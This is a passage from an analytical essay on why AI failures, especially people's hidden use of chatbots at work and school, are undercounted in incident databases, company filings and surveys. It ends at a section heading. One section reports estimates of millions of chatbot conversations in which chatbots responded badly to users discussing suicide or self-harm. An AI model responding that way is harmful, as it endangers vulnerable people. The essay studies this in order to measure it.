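Hidden use affects attribution most. The customer sees a letter from a clerk, and if the customer complains, the insurer will probably blame the clerk. Any record will then list the mistake as "clerical error", and anyone who knows that a chatbot was involved has little reason to correct it. Hidden use can also make detection less likely, because a supervisor who knew that a chatbot had written the summary might have checked it against the policy. Hidden use has little direct effect on capture and scope.

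The table shows how many of 10,000 failures from open use and 10,000 from hidden use remain after each filter. The pass rates are invented, and the last two are the same for both groups.

| Filter | Open use: pass rate | Failures left | Hidden use: pass rate | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80% | 8,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 7,200 | 30% | 1,800 |
| Recording | 80% | 5,760 | 40% | 720 |
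| Disclosure | 50% | 2,880 | 10% | 72 |
| Capture | 50% | 1,440 | 50% | 36 |
| Scope | 80% | 1,152 | 80% | 29 |

Each filter lets through at least half of the failures from open use, but only 12% pass all the filters and reach the database. For hidden use, 0.3% do. A failure from open use is therefore 40 times as likely to become an entry, and about 98% of the entries would concern open use, even though both kinds of use failed equally often. A reader of the database could easily conclude that hidden use is rare or safe.

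No one has measured the real pass rates, but researchers who work with these databases expect a gap of this kind. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. They list as a limitation that people may conceal unsanctioned AI use at work and in universities, so it is "infrequently reported despite high incidence in the real world". They give no figure for this.

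They did assign 80 of the 499 incidents, or 16%, to a category called "undisclosed or unwelcome use". That share doesn't measure hidden use either, because the category includes open use that people resented, such as AI images in place of an artist's work, and the only hidden use it includes is use that was later discovered. Malicious use, mostly deepfakes, accounts for 198 incidents. Victims of a deepfake scam have a reason to complain and often know or suspect that AI was involved, whereas the insurer's customer has only a wrong letter, which doesn't show that AI was involved.

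The database occasionally includes cases of hidden use. Incident 1512 concerns an opinion article that two Australian newspapers, *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age*, removed after undisclosed use of Microsoft's Copilot. In Incident 1823, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York learned that patient data from a radiology study had been entered into AI tools without authorisation. The database recorded the incident after the hospital published a notice to its patients. But the notice is about privacy, and the hospital would probably not have published it if the researchers had used the same tools on data without patient information and got wrong results.

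### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm show how few cases of a private harm reach these databases. The researchers searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were about individual people, three were safety tests and three were general accounts covering many users. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

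Their estimates of the total were far higher, at 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations. These estimates include every conversation in which the chatbot responded badly, whatever the user did next, while most of the individual entries in the database involve a death, an injury or a lawsuit. The gap shows that a bad response almost never becomes an entry unless something terrible follows. The ratio of the six individual cases from 2025 to the 4 million conversations, about one in 670,000, is therefore not the share of chatbot-linked suicides that the database records.

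The millions come from multiplying three inputs for each month.

| Input | Value | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million in January 2024, rising to 243 million in December 2025 | 18% of ChatGPT users are in the US; ChatGPT's share of web traffic equals its share of users; use grew in a straight line between known figures |
| Users who discuss suicide in a given week | 0.15% | A figure OpenAI published for ChatGPT in October 2025 also holds for earlier months, for US users and for other chatbots; each of these users has one such conversation a week |
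| Share of those conversations with a bad response | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's results for "challenging" conversations hold for all conversations and all chatbots; everyone used ChatGPT's default model |

Some of these assumptions probably make the estimate too high, because chatbots are likely to do better in ordinary conversations than in the challenging ones OpenAI used. Others lower it, since a distressed person may have several such conversations in a week, and chatbots can respond worse as a conversation gets longer. It is unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

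Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.67 (4/2.4), so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 (1.67/3) of its earlier level. The paper gives 0.55 but prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, which is about 1.8 and would mean that chatbots had become more dangerous.

Weekly bad responses rose until the middle of 2025 and then fell sharply, which the yearly totals don't show. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users is 51,000 conversations a week, and 60% of those is about 31,000 bad responses. In December 2025, 0.15% of 243 million is 364,500 conversations, and 8% of those is about 29,000. On these inputs, chatbots gave slightly fewer bad responses per week in December 2025 than in January 2024, with seven times as many users. The total for 2025 is higher only because use kept growing for seven months before the rate fell. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their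 method can't detect a rise and fall within a year.

That improvement depends heavily on the assumption that all chatbots improved when ChatGPT did. By late 2025, other products had about 40% of users, and Google had published no comparable data for Gemini, the largest of them. If those products had stayed at 60%, the overall rate in December would have been about 29% rather than 8%. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but there would have been 105,000 bad responses a week, more than three times the January 2024 figure.

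These conversations are about as private as AI use gets, but their number can still be estimated because they pass through OpenAI's servers and the company published a percentage. The insurer in the earlier example has no such figure for its clerks.

### Incidents divided by a measure of use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the trend in incidents per unit of use for AI as a whole in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI. They combined entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and abuse figures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents, and built an index of use from user numbers, the volume of text processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the use index rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

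Trout and colleagues checked this result by leaving out one or two of the data series at a time, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 combinations. This is a good test of whether one odd series drives the result, but it can't detect a bias that most of the incident series share. Underreporting is a plausible bias of this kind, because each failure becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing. If the recorded share of failures halved over the two years, the true rate fell by about 60% rather than 80%. To explain the whole decline, the recorded share would have had to drop to a fifth of its 2023 level. That seems unlikely for AI in general, but less unlikely for office work. Trout and colleagues concede that the true failure rate inside companies is unknown, because companies keep failures private to protect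 their reputations.

The OECD measures incidents as a share of all AI news. Its website says this share has fallen, while a conference talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reported that it was stable. Neither result is a failure rate, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much AI is used. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices and changed nothing else, the share of incidents would fall even though AI was no safer.

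Percentages within a database can mislead in a similar way. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public reports about AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and related systems. Real harm occurred in 184 of them, or 38%. But 285 of the reports came from security researchers who had found or demonstrated a weakness, and only five of those involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. If researchers published more demonstrations, the 38% would fall without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates.

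### What companies disclose

Companies know far more about their own AI failures than journalists do, but they have good reasons not to write them down. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor explains that a claimant's lawyer would ask a court to make the company hand over any detailed account of what went wrong and why. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting. McGregor notes that many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which give them some of the same information without requiring them to label anything a harm. The recording filter can therefore remove failures even when everyone involved knows that AI caused them.

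*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the public record of AI incidents also appears in companies' own disclosures. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases, including the two described here. For 1,901 of them, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

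| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after ("missed") | 950 | 50.0% |
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

A company may leave a type of risk out of its filing because it doesn't expect that risk to cost investors money, so a missed incident is not necessarily one the company tried to hide. Filings missed 33% of system failures, such as false information and security flaws, but 98% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies now describe AI risks much more fully, and the overall share missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

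Companies still rarely report actual events, and they disclosed only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves. Most filings that covered a risk did so in general terms and hardly changed after something went wrong. Filings already covered the type of risk in 24% of incidents for companies that only used the AI system, compared with 58% for companies that supplied it. Hidden use by employees takes place in companies that use AI, whose filings warn of the risks less often.

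The 50% figure doesn't measure the share of all failures that companies keep quiet about, because every incident in the study had already become public. A failure that a company kept secret is in neither the databases nor the filings. The sample also excludes OpenAI because it was not a listed company, although it was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

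### Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York

Mengesha and colleagues summarised the main legal duties to report AI incidents as they stood in May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" systems | Organisations that provide or deploy them | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
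| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |

None of these laws would reveal much hidden use by ordinary people. The two state laws apply only to developers. The EU law also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, but as Allmendinger and colleagues note, someone who uses AI privately doesn't count as a deployer. An employer may count as one, but it can't report AI use that its staff hide from it. Most cases would also fall below the reporting thresholds, since an invented quotation in a memo is not a catastrophe and would rarely be a serious incident.

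The laws may not add much to the public databases either. EU authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports they receive, and the state laws do not require public disclosure. A regulator could therefore know about an incident that neither database contains. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also mentions Chinese rules from 2023 that require AI services to report illegal content to the government. These rules cover what a chatbot produces, not whether a user later presents the output as their own work. In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define kinds of incident and prepare for federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports.

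A voluntary system that protected the people who reported could reach some hidden use that these laws can't. Wei and Heim explain that a single system rarely works well both for learning from failures and for punishing them, because people who expect a fine don't come forward. US aviation has at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and other staff. A similar programme for office workers might bring in cases like the insurance clerk's, but nobody would know how complete the count was, because workers can only report the errors they notice.

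### Driverless cars

Driverless cars avoid most of these problems. Anyone at the scene of a crash can see that nobody was driving, so attribution is easy. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has a standing order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Mengesha and colleagues place these filings in their strongest category of evidence. Operators also know how far their cars have travelled. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced in February 2026 that its cars had travelled more than 200 million miles without a driver. A researcher can divide crashes by miles to get a meaningful rate, which is impossible for the insurance clerks.

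Even minor events tend to enter the record. The Toyooka bus hit the wall on 9 November 2026. The city suspended the service and posted a notice explaining why, and by mid-November the crash had a number in the AI Incident Database. By contrast, a chatbot error that costs a customer thousands may leave no public trace.

Physical evidence and several independent reporters can make a record close to complete. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. The measured collision rate would then be only 9% too low, and a researcher could correct it by dividing by 0.91.

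Compulsory reporting still depends on companies being honest. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise filed a crash report that left out the dragging. It later recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. In November 2024, the US Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine.

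Cruise could misdescribe the crash, but it could not plausibly deny that it happened or that its software was driving. A woman was injured, and the car's own video showed the crash. A count of crashes based on the false report would still have been correct, but a count of people seriously hurt by driverless software could have been too low, because the report left out what the car did after the first impact.

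Failures are harder to attribute with driver-assistance systems, which leave a person in charge of the car. After a fatal crash into a house in Texas (Incident 1552), a Tesla driver reportedly said that driver assistance was on. A driver in that position has a reason to blame the software even if it was off, so attribution errors can inflate the count of AI failures. Investigators can check the driver's claim against the car's data. An employee who denies using AI has the opposite motive, and if the chatbot was on a personal phone, the employer usually has no data to check.

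## Surveys of people who hide their AI use

Employers often can't tell whether a worker used a chatbot, but anonymous surveys should reveal some of the use that people hide from bosses, clients and teachers. Some people hide it from researchers too, so surveys probably miss some AI use wherever people disapprove of it. How much they miss depends on why people hide their use and what they expect to lose by admitting it.

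### The cost of admitting AI use

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* that people expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI, and that the colleagues often do. Dolan (2025) describes their four experiments in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either AI or an ordinary dashboard program. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other groups, so they weren't just marking people down for needing help.

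The other two experiments tested hiring. In one, 1,718 people chose between job candidates, and their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. All the participants were judging strangers from short descriptions, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker among people who already work together.

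In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that disclosing AI use reduced trust every time. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students placed 16% less trust in a professor who used AI for grading, and clients placed 20% less trust in a graphic designer who used it. Adding that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it, didn't help. But trust fell even further when people kept quiet about using AI and someone else exposed them.

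Honesty is therefore the better choice for someone who is sure to be caught, but most people who use AI secretly can't be sure of that. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, give figures that help estimate how likely exposure would have to be for honesty to be the better choice. They paid people to count emojis in five pictures, and let most of them look up an AI's answers, which were always correct. Another 491 people then learned how many answers someone had looked up, and could spend some of their own money to reduce that person's £1 bonus by five pence for each penny spent. Everyone being judged had a perfect score, so only their use of AI differed.

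| Answers looked up | Bonus destroyed if the judges knew the actual use | Bonus destroyed if the judges saw only the person's own report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| All five | 35.8% | 32.3% |

A person who looked up all five answers would lose 32.3% of the bonus by admitting it and 11.5% by denying it. If exposure raised the loss to 35.8%, lying would still cost less on average unless the chance of exposure was above about 86% ((32.3 − 11.5)/(35.8 − 11.5)). The experiment did not include anyone caught in a lie, and an exposed liar would probably lose more. But even if exposure cost the whole bonus, lying would cost less on average if the chance of exposure was below about 24%. Someone using a chatbot on a personal phone could reasonably expect a lower risk.

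### Whether the penalty has faded

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers who reviewed identical code rated its author 9% less competent if they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) attributes the penalty entirely to reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. They marked AI users down by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among adopters. Only 41% of the engineers had adopted AI.

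Butler and colleagues ran a similar test at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Each of 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority (junior or senior) and AI use. The AI label had no detectable effect, although the engineers did rate junior authors as less competent. Almost all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. If adopters and non-adopters at Microsoft had the same attitudes as in the earlier study, the average penalty would be 0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46, or about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for a study of this size to detect. The two results are therefore compatible, and the difference may come from how many reviewers use AI rather than from a change in attitudes over time.

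Microsoft is an unusually favourable workplace for admitting AI use, because it sells AI tools. Some of its engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message attached to the code. In the written feedback the researchers checked, 12% of reviews of AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% of reviews of other code.

Other audiences still penalise AI use. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, an experiment published in October 2026, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, which is evidence against the idea that the penalty will fade as people grow up with AI. Schilke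 and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, also found in a new experiment and a replication that participants had less trust in people who disclosed AI use. Participants saw them as less typical of their profession, less committed to the work and less authentic. Disapproval also varies with the task. Research described in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* found much less disapproval of using AI to write code or organise schedules than of using it for personal messages.

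These differences can distort comparisons of AI failure rates between occupations. Suppose engineers disclose 90% of their AI use and doctors disclose 30%, but AI fails both groups equally often and observers catch the same share of failures. Dividing recorded failures by disclosed use would make the doctors' failure rate look three times as high as the engineers'.

### Reasons people give for secrecy

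*Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, asked 180 chatbot users whether they had ever used one secretly, and 112 (62%) said they had. The researchers collected 125 cases and identified eight reasons for secrecy, more than one of which could apply to a case. In 37 cases, a reason was that the subject of the conversation was private, such as a health problem or a sexual fantasy. These users would probably have hidden a web search on the same subject. Another 77 cases were about hiding the use of AI itself, and the remaining 11 were unclear.

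| Reason for hiding AI use | Cases |
|---|---|
| The user felt that it might be immoral, for instance that it was cheating | 26 |
| Others might think badly of the user's personality or attitude | 15 |
| The user doubted that AI was a sensible choice for the task | 9 |
| The user felt incompetent for needing it | 8 |
| Others might think the user incompetent | 8 |
| It might seem insincere in a personal relationship | 7 |
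| Others might consider it unethical | 6 |

More than half of these reasons (43 of 79) concern the users' own doubts about what they did. This is a problem for surveys because anonymity protects respondents from other people's judgment but not from their own. A student who feels that using ChatGPT was cheating may not want to report it even anonymously.

The 62% is the share of people who had secretly used a chatbot at least once, so it doesn't measure the share of AI use that is hidden. Someone who hid one conversation in a year counts the same as someone who hides AI use every day. Only 15% of the cases involved work tasks.

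Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 300 people imagined using a chatbot for one of six tasks. For a general information search, 40% would not have mentioned the chatbot, and 16% would have hidden it even if someone asked. For the other five tasks, which covered writing, schoolwork, office work and personal messages, the figures were 72% and 54%. Asking people directly should therefore reveal some hidden use, but about half the users in these five scenarios would still have preferred to hide it. The participants were reporting intentions in the winter of 2023–24, when chatbots were newer. People probably also find it easier to tell an anonymous researcher than a boss or a teacher.

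Whether people disclose their AI use also depends on who is asking. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some people would have told colleagues, but not clients, about their AI use. Freelancers have a particular reason to hide it from clients, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), because they need good public reviews to find more work. A company's records of a piece of work can therefore show AI use that its client's records do not.

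### Larger surveys of workers

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of hidden AI use at work. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*, 57% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI or had not been transparent about it. This is close to the 62% in the much smaller survey, but it could include employees who never thought to mention a chatbot as well as those who lied to a manager about using one.

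Some evidence suggests that concealment has become less common. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 2,037 US workers for WalkMe, a software company that sells AI products to employers. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Workers may have become more open, or they may have come to see AI-assisted work as their own. In the second case, they would answer "no" even if they told their employers no more than before.

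### The University of Chicago student survey

Surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by as much as 40 percentage points. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago in the winter of 2024–25 to find out whether this was due to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. About 60% said they used AI, but the students' estimate for their peers was about 90%. The gap in how often they used it was even larger. Imas said in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the most common answer for a student's own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for other students was four to five days.

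This method is called indirect questioning. A student who is embarrassed to admit using AI may still be willing to say that other students use it. The students surveyed are each other's peers, so if they all answered honestly and knew what their peers did, the rate of AI use they report for themselves should match the rate they report for their peers. If the rates differ, the higher one can indicate which way the answers are biased. Imas pointed out that in a workplace that encourages AI, employees might exaggerate their own use, and would then report more use for themselves than for their colleagues.

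Students may not know how many of their peers use AI. A student sees ChatGPT on several laptops in a lecture and hears friends talk about it, but doesn't notice the people who never use it. The Hechinger Report notes that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs and have casual sex. If they also overestimate AI use, 60% could be the correct figure and that error could explain the whole gap.

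Ling and colleagues tested their explanation by showing the two figures to another 98 undergraduates and asking why the figures differed. Most explanations were about shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, though one student suggested that a small group of heavy users had misled everyone else. Imas concluded that the true figure was much closer to 90%, and mentioned seeing ChatGPT open on computers all over the classroom. He acknowledged that nobody could be sure without data on what students did on their computers.

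The follow-up survey gives more reason to think that some students hid their use, but it doesn't show how many did. The 98 students knew no more about their peers' private habits than the first 338 did. They could explain why a student might lie, and perhaps why they would themselves, but not how much of the 30-point gap came from lying.

The wording of the question also makes 90% an unreliable estimate of AI use among these students, though the true figure may still be well above 60%. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that "the average student on campus uses AI", and Imas described asking about "a representative friend". Suppose that exactly 60% of students use AI and everyone knows it. All of them could correctly answer that the average student uses AI, because most students do. The survey would then show 60% for the students themselves and 100%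 for their peers, although nobody had lied or misjudged anything. The two figures would have to match only if each student answered for a particular peer chosen at random, or estimated the percentage of students who use AI.

Other survey methods ask people about their own AI use but keep individual answers private. In one, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't show whether that person uses AI. If 80% of respondents answer "yes", about 50 points come from heads and the other 30 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 60% of people use AI. Imas warned that this works less well when people don't want to admit something to themselves, which fits the reasons Zhang and colleagues collected. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) adds that such methods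 can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive. A related method, the list experiment, asks people only how many statements on a list are true of them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used it alongside logs of what participants did.

### From survey answers to a failure rate

Suppose 900 students at a university use AI, and 45 of them hand in an essay with a reference that AI invented. The true failure rate is 45/900, or 5% of users. If the university finds all 45 essays but takes its number of users from a survey in which only 600 students admit using AI, it will calculate a rate of 45/600, or 7.5%. The survey counts only two-thirds of users, so the measured rate is one and a half times the true rate.

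The error in a failure rate per day of use could be much larger than this error in the rate per student, because the students reported using AI much less often than they said their peers did. If they used AI four and a half days a week but reported half a day, the survey would include only a ninth of the days of use, and the measured failure rate would be nine times too high. This is an extreme case, since it takes the answers about peers at face value, but it shows how much use a survey can miss even when most users admit to some.

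The university could ask students about their AI errors instead of checking the essays. Students who deny using AI can't report an AI error without contradicting themselves, so the survey would record neither their AI use nor their errors. Other students may not know that the AI invented a reference, or may not want to admit it.

| How the university counts failures | Failures | Users | Measured rate |
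|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every essay and knows who used AI | 45 | 900 | 5% |
| Checks every essay but relies on the survey for use | 45 | 600 | 7.5% |
| Asks students, and those who admit using AI report every failure | 30 | 600 | 5% |
| Asks students, and those who admit using AI report two-thirds of their failures | 20 | 600 | 3.3% |

The last two rows assume that students who hide their use fail as often as the others. In the third row the two errors cancel, and the university gets the right rate by luck. If students who admit using AI are heavier users and account for 40 of the 45 failures, they could leave several of those failures unreported and the survey would still show a rate above 5%. The survey overestimates the rate if it records more than two-thirds of all failures, and underestimates it if it records fewer.

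Workers probably report far fewer AI errors than actually occur. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, and 66% said they had relied on its output without checking it for accuracy. People who don't check will miss many errors, especially those that no client or manager notices later. Some employees may blame AI for their own mistakes, which would push the 56% up, but this seems less common than overlooking an error. The 56% is also a share of employees rather than a failure rate, so someone who made one mistake in a thousand uses counts the same as someone who makes one every day.

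## Chat logs matched to the work of paid research participants

To measure how much AI use a survey misses, researchers need a record of what people actually did. Sehgal and colleagues obtained one for workers on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people small sums to fill in questionnaires and do other short tasks. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to the times when they were doing Prolific studies. They also surveyed 2,500 workers in the US, the UK and Canada, asking some directly about AI use and others through a method that hides individual answers.

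| Method | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 workers | Workers who had ever used AI on a study | 11.3% |
| List experiment | 1,996 workers | Workers who had ever used AI on a study | 14.2% |
| Chat logs | 408 weekly ChatGPT users | Workers who had ever used ChatGPT on a study | 68.4% |
| Chat logs | 712,930 submissions by those 408 workers | Submissions on which ChatGPT helped | 1.00% |

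### List experiments and randomised response

In a list experiment, one group of people counts how many statements on a harmless list are true of them, and another group does the same with a sensitive statement added. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages, and the difference comes from the sensitive item:

estimated share = mean count with the sensitive item − mean count without it

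One of the Prolific lists had three harmless statements about the worker's latest study, such as that it asked about politics or current events. The sensitive statement was "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." Workers reported only how many statements were true, so an answer of "two" didn't reveal which two. If the average count were 1.10 without the sensitive statement and 1.24 with it, about 14% of workers must have counted it.

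This privacy makes estimates much less precise. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculated that with typical lists and 2,000 respondents, a list experiment's estimate has about 14 times the variance of one from a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

Sehgal and colleagues used a double list, which roughly halves the variance. Every worker answered two lists with different harmless statements, and the sensitive statement appeared in only one of them. Workers who saw it in list A served as the comparison group for list B, and vice versa. The researchers averaged the two differences. Even so, the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.7% to 18.7%. The direct question had a narrower interval, 8.7% to 14.3%, although it went to only a quarter as many people.

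The coin toss described earlier is a form of randomised response, but it disguises only "yes" answers. A die can disguise both answers. Suppose each worker secretly rolls a die, says "no" after a one and "yes" after a six, and answers truthfully after any other number. Workers who have used AI will say "yes" five times in six, and the others one time in six. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, give the general formula, which for this die becomes:

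estimated share = (share answering "yes" − 1/6) / (5/6 − 1/6)

If 25% of workers say "yes", the estimate is (0.25 − 0.167)/0.667, or 12.5%.

List experiments and randomised response can both uncover answers that people hide. In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment by 57.6% to 42.4%, although a poll the day before had found only 44% opposed. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later telephoned people in 19 counties who had voted and compared their answers with the official results. Direct questions underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 percentage points in most counties. The list experiment came closer, and randomised response came closer still.

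### How the researchers read the logs

The 408 workers had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study and later agreed to share their Prolific records. The records ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Sehgal and colleagues found 12,564 submissions (1.76% of the total) during which the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message. They then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied anything that could answer part of the study the worker was taking. It had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total. The rate did not detectably rise over the period.

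The lead author labelled 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88. The model's mistakes can't push the share of assisted submissions above 1.76%, but they could inflate the 68.4% considerably, because one wrongly flagged submission is enough to count a non-user as a user. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated conversations, a worker who chatted with ChatGPT about other things during 20 submissions, and never used it on a study, would have a 64% chance of being counted as a user.

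### The gap between the survey and the logs

The donors all used ChatGPT at least weekly, while the survey was open to anyone on Prolific. But in a follow-up with 500 of the surveyed workers, 63.4% said they also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of these weekly users had used it on a study, as the donors had, they would make up 43% of all surveyed workers, even if nobody else had done so. The survey question also covered every AI tool, which should have raised the figure further.

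Chance can't explain this gap, because the upper end of the list experiment's interval is only 18.7%. If the 14.2% figure is right, at most about 22% of the weekly users in the survey have used AI on a study, which is a third of the rate among donors.

The amount of work the donors had done may explain part of the gap. They averaged about 1,750 submissions each in the matched records. Someone who uses AI on one submission in 1,000 has an 83% chance of having used it at least once after 1,750 submissions, but an 18% chance after 200. The survey included relatively few beginners, but its respondents may still have had less experience than the donors.

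People who donate chat logs may also differ from those who don't. Of 2,884 weekly users who qualified for the earlier study, 767 completed it and donated their histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of the companion service Character.AI who donated their chats had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who didn't. Such people might use ChatGPT for more things, including Prolific studies. But workers with something to hide might refuse to donate, which would make the 68.4% too low. The later request for Prolific records seems to have caused less distortion. The 425 who agreed and the 342 who didn't had almost the same number of ChatGPT conversations per day, and the invitation did not mention the donated chats.

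The log-based count also includes ChatGPT use that many workers wouldn't consider help. Someone who asked ChatGPT for one fact during a long questionnaire may not think they used AI to complete the study. Workers had only one exchange with ChatGPT in 40% of the assisted submissions. The researchers couldn't check whether workers put ChatGPT's answers into their submissions.

Many workers had probably forgotten that they had used AI. The 21 heaviest users account for 64% of the assisted submissions. The other 258 or so users had about ten each, spread over as much as three years. Only 13.5% of the donors had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their submissions. If weekly users in the survey behaved the same way and only these regular users remembered, about 9% of the surveyed workers would have said "yes" (0.634 × 13.5%), which is close to the 11.3% who did. The match may be a coincidence, but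 forgetting on that scale would not be surprising. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies* (2021), which compared people's reports of their digital media use with logs, raised concerns about research that relies only on self-reports.

Some workers may have lied because they were answering on the platform that pays them, didn't believe that their answers were anonymous, and feared for their accounts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found evidence that some workers deny using AI even when they have had no time to forget it. At the end of a questionnaire about drones on Prolific, they asked participants whether they had used AI to fill it in, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. None of the 150 participants said yes, although the researchers had flagged five of them for repeatedly copying and pasting text. The flags may have been wrong,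 and five people are too few to estimate how common lying is.

Forgetting and the broad definition probably explain more of the gap than lying does, because they affect the many workers who used ChatGPT only a few times. But the logs don't record what workers remembered or believed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap each cause explains.

### Why the list experiment did not close the gap

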